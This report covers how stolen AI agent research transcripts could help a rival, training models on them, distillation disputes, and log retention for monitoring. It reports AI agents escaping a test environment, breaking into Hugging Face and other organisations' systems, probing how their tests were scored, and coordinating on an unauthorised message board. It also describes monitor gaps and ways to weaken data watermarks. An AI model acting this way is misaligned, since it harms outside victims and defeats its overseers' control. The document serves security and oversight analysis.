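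Liu and colleagues tested extension by giving agents five research tasks, with eight hours and up to $50 of model use for each. All the agents started from the official solution and had to improve on it. Some had a polished write-up of that solution, while others had a package that included earlier agents' failed attempts. Liu and colleagues removed every attempt that had beaten the official solution, so no agent could copy a better answer.

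The failure records saved time at the start of all five tasks. On a task about writing programs in Rust, the agent with the records began a library of hand-written code after nine minutes. The agent without them spent about six hours on different prompts and came to the same idea only after 395 minutes. On another task, the agent without the records tried an approach that the records listed as a dead end. It dropped the approach, but later forgot the failure and tried the same approach again more than five hours after the first attempt.

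Sonnet 4.6 did better with the records than without them on three tasks, but worse on the other two. One of these was to speed up a calculation on a GPU. The agent with the records kept to the design they recommended. The agent without them kept redesigning its program and, after 48 minutes, compressed the input into 8-bit numbers, an idea that wasn't in the records. On the other task, the agent with the records tried every alternative design they listed and found none better than a simpler one. The agent without them spent the full eight hours refining a single design and won.

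The records helped the older, weaker Sonnet 4.5 on both of these tasks. On the GPU task, where lower scores are better, the agent scored 0.27 with the records and 0.64 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaker model needed a list of things to try, while the stronger one could find better approaches than those listed.

The less able reader got more out of the records, which qualifies the idea of absorptive capacity. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. A thief with a strong agent could reduce the risk by giving the records to only some copies of the agent and comparing their results with those of the other copies. A real archive would also include the company's best solutions, which Liu and colleagues deliberately left out, so the thief could start where the company had stopped.

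### What the files depend on

A long record can be hard to interpret without some knowledge of the task. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe software that helps evaluators follow such records. They tried it on one of the research projects that Kirgis and colleagues had given to agents. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated to helpers. Before the software can classify what the agents were doing, the user has to describe the task and define the categories. The user starts with the project's brief and setup materials, then asks its designers or other experts about anything missing. A thief who stole the brief couldn't ask the designers what it left out.

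Company code also depends on private libraries. A transcript shows an agent's call to an internal function and the result, but not necessarily the function's code. A script copied from the transcript may fail at its first line if the thief hasn't stolen the library too.

An agent with a clear record of what code should do can sometimes write a substitute for software that doesn't work. In one of Liu and colleagues' reproduction tests, the original code used JAX, a programming framework for machine learning. The agent with the package rewrote the method in another framework, PyTorch, which cut the memory needed from 30.8 to 1.8 gigabytes. It then trained 17 models, while the agent with the paper and original code struggled with JAX and completed only three training attempts. JAX is public and models have learned it well, so a private library would be harder to replace.

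Some improvements are specific to certain hardware. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the speedrun record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining kernels and the way they load data from memory. A thief with a different kind of chip might have to redo most of that work for a gain of less than 2%. Muon, by contrast, is a general method for updating a model's weights, and it earlier cut training time by 21%.

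Rewriting kernels may be harder for a thief who uses open models. In *AutoLab* (2026), a set of 36 long research and engineering tasks, the best open model, Kimi K2.6, averaged 0.46, compared with 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6. The open models were particularly weak on kernels for Nvidia's chips. The test dates from June 2026, and Kimi K3's speedrun results suggest that open models have improved since.

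Missing data is harder to work around. Everyone in the speedrun trains on the same public text, so anyone can run a record-setting script and compare the loss. A company's log may include the name of its private dataset and even a description of how the company made it, but it won't include terabytes of training text. A thief who substitutes other data will get a different loss, and can't easily tell whether the data or a mistake in the code caused the difference. If Ho is right that much of recent progress came from better data, the missing dataset is a serious gap in the stolen records.

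Notes written for one model may also work poorly for another. In the 2025 benchmark, adding the prose and the paper to the pseudocode usually made o3-mini do worse, but R1 did better with all three hints than with any one of them. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and produced faulty code. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling each note with the kind of model that wrote it, so that a later model can ignore advice it no longer needs. Such labels would help a thief's agents as well as the company's.

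Kimi K3 did about as well in two different agent programs, which gives little reason to think that a thief needs the original agent software. It got down to 2,930 steps in Prime Intellect's software and 2,974 in Kimi Code, a difference small enough to be luck.

### Results that change with scale

A method that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one, or make it worse. Muon did transfer. Contestants developed it on the speedrun's small model, and METR (2026) notes that developers later used it for the frontier-scale models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But Muon is famous partly because it transferred so well, so it may not be typical. A stolen archive will contain many small improvements that nobody has tested on a large model, with no sign of which ones will work there.

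Testing the records takes a lot of computing time. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used roughly 14,000 chip-hours to make about 10,000 runs on the speedrun in May 2026. OpenRSI, a project that is building tests of AI research agents, lists 18,432 chip-hours for a single run of its pre-training task, more than all the speedrun runs combined. That task involves models of 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters, which are still tiny by the standards of leading companies.

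The most valuable records may be logs of large training runs. If a company has tried 20 promising methods at full scale and found that three work, a thief can learn which three from the logs in a few minutes and avoid paying for the other 17 tests. The thief still has to test whether those three work with different data and a different model.

### Filling the gaps by experiment

A thief with a capable agent doesn't need a complete record, because the agent can test its guesses. Agents are well suited to reproducing a result when the stolen log gives the number they have to match. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents can now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. On one *AutoLab* task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to speed up a program that took about 750 milliseconds. The model made 44 rounds of changes in roughly 40 minutes and cut the time to 18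 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the reference solution.

How far experiments can replace a record depends on how many runs are needed and how long each one takes. Suppose a stolen script lacks ten settings and each has four plausible values. If the agent can test the settings one at a time, it needs at most 40 runs. At three minutes a run, as in the speedrun, this takes two hours. If the settings affect each other so strongly that the agent has to try every combination, it needs 4^10, or about a million, runs, which would take six years one after another. An agent would guess sensibly and stop early when a run went badly, so the real number would usually be much closer to 40.

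If each large training run took a month, even 40 would take more than three years, unless the thief had enough chips to run several at once. A record of the ten missing settings would therefore save years, compared with two hours in the speedrun.

Experiments can fill only the gaps the agent notices. A missing setting usually causes an error or a higher loss, so the agent knows something is wrong. If the record leaves out a better method that the company discussed but never tried, nothing in the code will fail, so noticing the gap depends more on the agent's judgement. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering in a project and still reach a worthless conclusion.

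Better agents will make incomplete records easier to use, but they will also make many records less necessary. An agent that can repair a stolen recipe for a small model in an afternoon may be able to discover a similar recipe in a week.

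## Training a rival's model on stolen research transcripts

A thief can also train a model on stolen transcripts. Given enough of an agent's work, the model might pick up some of the agent's skill and apply it to problems the company never studied, so the thief could gain more than the findings in the transcripts.

### Learning to predict the next action

Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded behaviour. The model receives a transcript up to some point, including the task and the agent's earlier actions and tool results, and predicts what the agent wrote next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the text the agent actually wrote more likely.

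Much of a transcript is text the agent didn't write, such as error messages and the contents of files. The model needs this text as context, but it shouldn't learn to invent tool outputs. Developers therefore leave it out of the loss, as *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes for agents that do research on the web. The loss for one transcript is:

L(θ) = −Σ_i m_i log p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Here x_i is the i-th token of the transcript, and p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to it given the tokens before it. The mask m_i is 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 otherwise.

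The table shows a made-up run with three actions, each treated as a single token.

| What the model has read so far | What the agent did next | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run has failed | Opened the log | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The log shows a jump in the loss at step 4,000 | Inspected the data used at that step | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The data is garbled | Went back to an earlier copy and skipped the data | 0.1 | 0.5 |

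The chance that the model makes all three choices rises from 1% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) to 20% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, falls from 4.6 to 1.6. The log and the garbled data add nothing to the loss, although the model has to read them to make the right choice.

### What a copy could learn

Debugging is the easiest skill to find in transcripts. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained small models on GPT-5's attempts at machine-learning tasks. Before training, the models failed mostly because they repeated the same useless edits until they ran out of steps. Afterwards, they usually broke out of these loops and tried something else, and their most common failure was submitting work in the wrong format.

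Transcripts also show the order in which an agent ran its experiments. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, tested how much the order matters, using the code histories of 599 human research projects. They had a model write general advice from the decisions in 19 projects. A second model used the advice to predict the next decision in 134 other projects, and a third scored each prediction from 0 to 4 by its similarity to the real decision. The average score was 1.33 without advice, 1.33 with advice based on the finished papers, and 1.62 with advice based on the decisions. Advice based on the same decisions in shuffled order gave an average of 1.35, so nearly all of the gain depended on the order.

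In the same histories, researchers later dropped or replaced about 24% of the 13,271 decisions. Training on such records can expose a model to what people knew when they abandoned an idea.

### Why copying actions can miss the judgement

In the made-up run, the agent skipped the data because it was garbled. If garbled data caused every loss spike in the stolen records, a model trained on them could learn to skip data whenever the loss spikes, even when the spike is harmless. To learn the difference, the model would need records with either enough harmless spikes that the agent ignored or a truthful account of the agent's reasons.

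Gong and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict researchers' decisions. With more training, the model kept giving higher probabilities to the real decisions, but its own proposals stopped improving after three passes through the data. The team then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model made proposals and received rewards for those that resembled the real decisions. The proposals' average score rose from 1.20 to 1.51 out of 4. That score measures only resemblance to the researchers' decisions, which may have been poor.

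A model trained on stolen transcripts can also pick up the original agent's bad habits. *TraceML* (2026) compared two research agents with people who had entered the same machine-learning contests. It found gaps in how the agents explored ideas, checked their results and switched between types of model. The agents also tended to keep making small changes to one solution.

### Errors that build up

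Imitation works best in situations that resemble the training data. One wrong action can put the copy in a situation the original agent never faced, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. It will spend an average of about two steps off course in a 20-step task and about seven in a 40-step task, so doubling the task's length more than triples the number of steps off course. If it recovered after one step each time, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

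Research transcripts have an advantage over polished demonstrations here because they show agents making many mistakes and often correcting them. A copy trained on those corrections can learn something about how to recover from its own mistakes. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a way to add more examples of recovery. A preliminary model searches failed runs for decisions that tend to cause trouble, and the developers then obtain better actions for similar situations. A thief could do the same with any capable model, but couldn't query the original agent to see what it would have done.

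### Choosing which runs to copy

A rival that trained a model on every stolen transcript would teach it to imitate failed runs as well as successful ones. Cai and colleagues collected about 34,000 GPT-5 runs and kept 17,000. Keeping only runs that beat the starting solution worked best of the selection rules they tested. About 35% of the raw runs were too long for the training set-up, and leaving these out worked better than cutting them short.

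A good run can also get worse towards the end. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained a model on attempts at old contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. They discarded any run whose best entry placed below the 40% mark on the contest's leaderboard. If later entries were on average more than 5% worse than the best one, they cut the run off soon after its peak. For example, they would cut off a run that peaked at 0.80 and then averaged 0.70, a 12.5% decline. They kept mistakes made before the peak, along with the agent's recovery from them.

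Stricter filters can remove the most useful lessons. *LiteResearcher* (2026), which trains agents for web research, drops runs with more than two failed tool calls. In a research laboratory, the same rule would discard much of the debugging. But a filter that checks only the final result may keep sloppy work. In the 558 runs by scientific agents published in *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026), the three leading models had success rates of 84% to 89%, yet Claude Opus 4.6 made about 30 times as many errors as GPT-5.4.

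Even successful runs usually need cleaning. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports that raw runs by strong models often contain repeated text, broken tool calls and calls to nonexistent tools. A thief also has to convert the company's tool calls into a format their own software accepts. *ZGCM-1* (2026) found that mismatched formats made trained agents substantially worse, and that training on agents' runs alone, without general data, also did harm.

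Failed runs can be used for training. *Seer* (2026) uses them to train a separate model that estimates whether a run is heading for a correct answer. An agent could use that estimate to decide when to stop. Failed runs matter to a thief because they can account for most of what the victim spent on agents' research.

### Evidence from small models

No public study appears to have trained a model on a leading AI company's internal research transcripts. The closest studies used records of AI runs that researchers generated for the purpose. In early 2025, researchers trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. The trained model, s1, scored 50% on a 30-question mathematics contest, up from 27% before the training. A 2024 project called SWE-Gym trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 491 complete runs of coding agents, which raised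 the share of real software faults it could fix in a standard test set from 7.0% to 20.6%.

The 2026 studies, which include Du and colleagues and Cai and colleagues, are closer to the case of stolen research records. Another of them, *Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026), turned 1,000 AI papers into tasks in which an agent has to beat the paper's method. Lu, Konan and Liu released about 6,400 hours of agents' attempts. On their scale, an idea that only matches the paper scores 0, and the leading models score about 100.

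| Study | Training data | Base model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | General coding and tool-use runs | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Medals in 22 old Kaggle contests | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| Du and colleagues | 636 machine-learning and science runs, added to the coding runs | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Medals in the same contests | 47.0% | 62.1% |
| Cai and colleagues | 17,000 machine-learning runs | Qwen3-8B | MLGym, a set of research tasks | 0.892 | 0.973 |
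| Cai and colleagues | The same 17,000 runs | Qwen3-8B | MLAgentBench, a different set | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1,000 ideas with the reasoning behind them | Qwen3-8B | Median score of ideas on ten unseen papers | 41 | 84 |

The Kaggle result is the most relevant to theft, because a few hundred well-chosen research runs added more than the general coding runs did. The MLGym gain is less certain, because the trained model's score varied between repeats by almost as much as it improved. Lu and colleagues tested only their model's ideas, and a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried them out.

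All of these student models were small, and most of them learned from much stronger models. A rival with a model almost as good as the victim's has less to learn, and these studies can't show how much less. Cai and colleagues also describe their method as teaching agents to carry out and refine experiments, not to explore or find new ideas. The evidence that transcripts can pass on competent engineering is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can pass on research judgement.

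### Learning by practice instead

A rival can train its model to do research without copying anyone, by giving it research problems, grading the attempts and rewarding the better ones. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They removed result figures from published papers and asked the model to reproduce them by running its own experiments. For each figure, the model had one hour and the use of a seventh of a high-end chip, and it could give coding jobs to GPT-5.5.

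The model practised on 242 figures from machine-learning papers. The tasks had no simple right answer, so another agent graded each attempt. It could inspect and rerun the code, and it judged whether the figure looked right and whether the experiment tested the paper's claim. It also estimated which steps deserved the credit.

The trained model, called Faraday, beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the figures it had practised on. It also beat both on 60% of 68 figures it had not seen before, taken from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Its average score on those 68 figures was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. In one attempt, when training a network failed, Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

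The grader is the study's weak point. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts, though the correlation between two experts was itself only 0.30. Experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 comparisons, but Falck and colleagues had picked cases where the grader strongly favoured Faraday.

Practice also taught something that written instructions did not. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions using the grader's comments on earlier attempts. The instructions named the faults, but GPT-5.5 hardly improved. As with Polanyi's cyclists, knowing what you did wrong is different from being able to do it right. If practice on public papers can teach a small model to supervise a larger one, a rival has less need to steal records of how the victim's staff do it.

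### What stolen data would save

In the Kaggle study, a final round of reinforcement learning after imitation raised the medal rate from 62.1% to 72.7%, matching the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. This round rewarded the model after each experiment. Two standard methods that rewarded it only at the end of the run lowered the rate to 56.1% and 60.6%. Imitation had already supplied about 70% of the total gain, so a thief with good transcripts could skip much of the work.

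But a rival may be able to do that part of the work cheaply without stealing anything. Most of the 636 runs came from GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download. Building all 1,000 tasks in *Scientist World* took about 2,300 chip-hours and 51 billion tokens of model input, which would cost $51,000 at $1 per million. Falck and colleagues' training ran for at least 461 rounds of 80 attempts. If each attempt used its full hour, the experiments took about 5,300 chip-hours, not counting the computing time for running and training the models. A large AI company could easily afford any of this.

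Stolen records would save much more where experiments are expensive. After imitation training, Lu and colleagues improved their model further with 1,500 ideas that agents had already tested, and the median score rose from 84 to 106. This step needed only the results of old experiments. At $3 per chip-hour, producing 1,500 results of its own would cost a rival $45,000 if each experiment took 10 chip-hours, and $4.5 million if each took 1,000. A stolen archive could give the rival results from the larger experiments for free, including results from models the company has not released.

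The thief wouldn't need much of the archive, but the difficulty would be choosing the right part. The data for the 636 runs came to about 302 million tokens, or 1.2 gigabytes of plain text. That is less than three times the estimated output of Anthropic's 800-hour supervision project, and the thief could take it out in a little over a day under a limit of one gigabyte a day.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

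AI companies already accuse each other of training on copied outputs, though these outputs are obtained through customer access to a model rather than a break-in. This method, called distillation, is also a normal way for a company to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

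In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, it attributed extraction campaigns to seven laboratories. ClawBeat's news summary, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), reports 151 million exchanges in a single Alibaba campaign aimed at Claude's reasoning. The June and September figures may overlap.

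In a September 8 advisory, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale,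 2026) reported that China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

The accusers supplied the exchange counts, which don't measure how much the copied outputs improved anyone's model or, as EconoTimes points out, how far China's AI industry depends on distillation. The counts do suggest that rivals consider such data worth a lot of effort.

Distillation through a customer account lets the attacker choose the questions, which theft does not. But the attacker reaches only released models, gets little of their reasoning and learns nothing about the company's own experiments. Stolen transcripts could include output from unreleased models, more of the models' reasoning and details of those experiments. The two methods overlap, because some of the accused laboratories allegedly bought other users' transcripts from resellers. Martindale considers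 such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

### Hidden reasoning and traceable marks

Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, because a copy trained only on actions has to infer the reasons for them. But Panfilov and colleagues found a way around this protection, and hiding the reasoning does little against a thief inside the company's network.

A company can also mark its data so that it can identify models trained on that data. One kind of mark is a watermark, a slight statistical bias in which words a model picks. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that such a watermark can leave detectable traces in a model trained on the text, even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

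Harmless habits can also be evidence that a rival trained its model on stolen transcripts. Suppose that in each of 20 situations, a company's agents always give a temporary file the same one of ten equally natural names. An unrelated model would match about two of the 20 choices by chance. The probability that it would match 12 or more is less than one in ten million.

Marks don't stop anyone from using the data, and a careful thief can weaken them by having another model rewrite the transcripts. The company also needs access to the rival's model to test for the marks, which it won't get if the rival uses the model only for its own research. Finding the marks doesn't prove a break-in, since the rival may have bought marked transcripts from a reseller. A company could tell the difference by using one set of marks for internal research and another for customers, as long as it didn't spread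 the internal marks itself by training its public models on the internal records.

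## How long to keep the agents' logs

The simplest protection is to keep fewer transcripts, because a thief can't read or train on one that the company has deleted. Each extra week of storage gives a thief more to take, but companies need the same transcripts to find out what their agents have done and to repeat their experiments, and courts may want them as evidence.

### Monitoring and investigation

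Software does nearly all of the monitoring. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. Other AI models filter and summarise these, and people then review about 50, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' runs go on to further review.

Anthropic's reviewers almost always read a transcript within a week of its creation, so routine monitoring doesn't need a large archive, but a surge of flags would. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once. Reviewers who read 50 a week would need 100 weeks to finish, and a company that kept transcripts for only four weeks would delete most of the flagged ones unread. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but they would have to work 25 times faster to finish in four weeks,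 which may not be possible.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It already monitored its internal coding agents and long-running sessions, but not every run that used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious violation in another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the run. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

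A monitor like this works on new output, but an investigation can take weeks. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' complete reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. These records showed that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face also reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs, but those logs couldn't contain the agents' reasoning.

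The researchers had to go back to OpenAI twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to examine a more complete set of transcripts. They learned only on the last visit, on August 15 and 16, that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. The events they studied ended on July 13. Under a strict four-week limit, OpenAI would have deleted the last of the transcripts by August 10. A company can suspend deletion if it learns of an incident before the transcripts are deleted.

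The same investigation shows how reviewers' needs conflict with secrecy. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let METR publish only 30 of them, to protect intellectual property. When METR later assessed Anthropic, it had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least knew that something important was missing.

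### How long incidents go unnoticed

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents, among 141,006 test runs in which it could have reached the internet. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found all three within a day of starting the search. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

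The search missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It scanned these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of its risks, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted the company's assurance that routine monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He pointed out that Anthropic had not noticed these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

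A fault in one of Anthropic's safeguards lasted even longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a single setting switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it could search them later. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scanned them, and people then checked 62 conversations flagged as high-risk. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

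These few cases, all from one company, can't establish how long a typical incident goes unnoticed. They are also a biased sample, because nobody can find an old incident once its logs are gone. Better live monitoring should shorten the delay. In one recent case at OpenAI, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though it took two and a half hours to stop the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that stops a test and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. But developers can only build a live monitor for problems they have thought of. Anthropic's searches were useful because the company could check old records for something it only thought to look for months later.

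### The value of an archive to a thief

Longer storage adds less to a thief's haul than the number of files suggests, because old methods lose value. Suppose a laboratory produces records of equal value every week, and each record loses half of its value to a rival every h weeks. A record that is t weeks old then has 2^(−t/h) of its original value. If the laboratory keeps everything for T weeks, the live value in store is proportional to:

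h(1 − 2^(−T/h))

With a half-life of 26 weeks, this comes to 26 × (1 − 2^(−4/26)), or 2.63, for four weeks of storage and 26 × (1 − 2^(−52/26)), or 19.5, for 52 weeks. A 52-week archive is worth about 7.4 times as much as a four-week one, although it contains 13 times as many records.

The table divides these values by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to convert them into weeks of new output, and compares the results with the delays at Anthropic.

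| Storage period | Live value, in weeks of new output | Share of the value of a permanent archive | Would the April runs still exist in late July? | Would the January run still exist in August? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3.8 | 10% | No | No |
| 26 weeks | 18.8 | 50% | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| 52 weeks | 28.1 | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| 104 weeks | 35.2 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent | 37.5 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

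Deleting all logs after four weeks would keep 90% of a permanent archive's value from a thief, but it would have destroyed the evidence of at least two of Anthropic's four incidents. A company that already keeps logs for a year gains little security by deleting older ones, because extending storage from one year to two adds only about seven weeks' worth of value to what could be stolen. A thief most wants the newest records, which the company can't delete because its monitors and reviewers are still using them.

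The half-life of 26 weeks is an assumption. If records lost half of their value every four weeks, a year's archive would be worth only twice as much as a four-week one. With a half-life of two years, it would be worth 11 times as much. With the 26-week half-life, the ratio is 7.4, but it would fall to about 4.9 if the value of each week's new records doubled every 26 weeks as companies ran more agents, because old records would make up a smaller part of the total. The value may grow more slowly than the volume, though, since more text doesn't necessarily contain more insight.

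The formula also assumes that the thief copies the archive once and leaves. A thief who stays on the network for half a year can take each week's records as the agents write them. That thief would end up with 30 weeks of records from a company that keeps a four-week archive, and 78 weeks from one that keeps a year's. With the 26-week half-life, the 78 weeks of records would be worth only about 1.6 times as much as the 30. Early deletion therefore protects much better against a quick theft than against a long intrusion.

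### Six ways to reduce the risk

A company doesn't have to choose between keeping everything on its network and deleting it.

| Option | Effect on a thief | Loss for safety | Loss for science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete early | Less to take in a single theft | Evidence of incidents that come to light late | Comparisons with older experiments |
| Keep only summaries | Less detail, but the main findings remain | Anything the summary left out or got wrong | Settings, code and raw results |
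| Keep only flagged transcripts | Very few transcripts to take | Anything the monitors missed | Nearly all ordinary experiments |
| Encrypt logs and hold the keys separately | Copied files are unreadable without the keys | Time, or all the evidence if someone loses the keys | Easy browsing |
| Move old logs offline | An intruder on the network can't reach them | Time at the start of an investigation | Quick access to past work |
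| Restrict search | Harder to find anything, unless the thief copies the files and indexes them elsewhere | Little, if investigators keep full access | Staff and agents may repeat old failures |

Keeping only summaries is probably the worst compromise, though it is the most tempting. Summaries are far easier than transcripts to copy unnoticed. Suppose a full set of transcripts is worth 100 units to a rival and the summaries are worth 30. If a thief has a 2% chance of getting the transcripts out unnoticed and a 20% chance with the summaries, the expected loss is 2 units from the transcripts and 6 from the summaries. Deleting only the transcripts would then remove the smaller risk.

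A lab that keeps only summaries of its agents' logs has deleted what an investigator would need. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Researchers later reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw, and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased and that Claude had been reckless. If Anthropic had kept only a summary written in July, it would have had no way to test its first explanation. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it has not extensively evaluated the repeated summarising its reviewers rely on.

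A test score leaves out even more than a summary does. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Someone who saw only its score might have concluded that it lacked the skill, when in many cases it hadn't tried. Records of failures also help companies design better tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unexpected failures in a model OpenAI was trying out internally. The company paused access and used what it learned to build new evaluations.

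A company that kept only flagged transcripts would need very little storage, but this works only if the monitors catch what matters. The classifiers weren't running on the contractor platforms, so a company with this policy would have kept nothing from those eleven months. The flagged transcripts would also be a poor sample for research, because they would show little about how agents normally behave.

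Encryption and offline storage lose much less. A company could encrypt each week's logs with a different key and have a separate team hold the keys. A thief who got a year's archive and one key could read at most one of the archive's 28 weeks' worth of new output, or less than 4%. The company could also delete a week's logs by destroying the key, which makes every backup copy unreadable at once. However, a thief who broke into the system that holds the keys could read everything. The monitors also need to read each transcript before the company archives it.

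Moving old logs offline has a similar effect. If a company kept four weeks of transcripts on its network and the other 48 weeks offline, an intruder could reach only about 13% of the archive's live value. The company would still have had the January run in August. However, investigations would start more slowly. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. If staff had first needed to fetch the logs from offline storage, the tests might have continued longer.

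Large searches are the hardest case for both methods, because unlocking 481 million transcripts at once would expose all of them. A company could limit this exposure by searching in two stages, as Anthropic did. The first stage needed only simple software, which a company could run inside the protected store. It would then release only the transcripts selected for closer reading, about 2% of the total in Anthropic's case.

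Access records show who opened or copied a transcript, and a company has good reason to keep them for several years, whatever it does with the transcripts themselves. Linwei Ding, for example, had been copying Google's documents for well over a year before he resigned. Access records take up little space, and a rival could learn almost nothing about the research from them.

### What the law requires

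The EU AI Act has the most specific rule on logs, but it hardly applies to research agents. The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the systems. The Act doesn't list AI research as a high-risk use, and it exempts research and development on a model before its release.

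In the EU, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they must keep the data they gather on such incidents for at least five years. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's practices for models that the Act covers. OpenAI also has internal rules, which may define catastrophic risk differently and don't depend on the Act's thresholds for computing power.

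California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets no minimum storage period for transcripts, but a developer that redacts its published safety documents must keep the complete versions for five years. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with added requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

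Stan points out that the European reporting duties begin when a company knows of an incident, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it is to find out. A company that deletes its logs after four weeks avoids that expense and may never learn of an incident it would have to report. Unless lawmakers also set a minimum storage period, the reporting rules give companies a reason to delete logs early.

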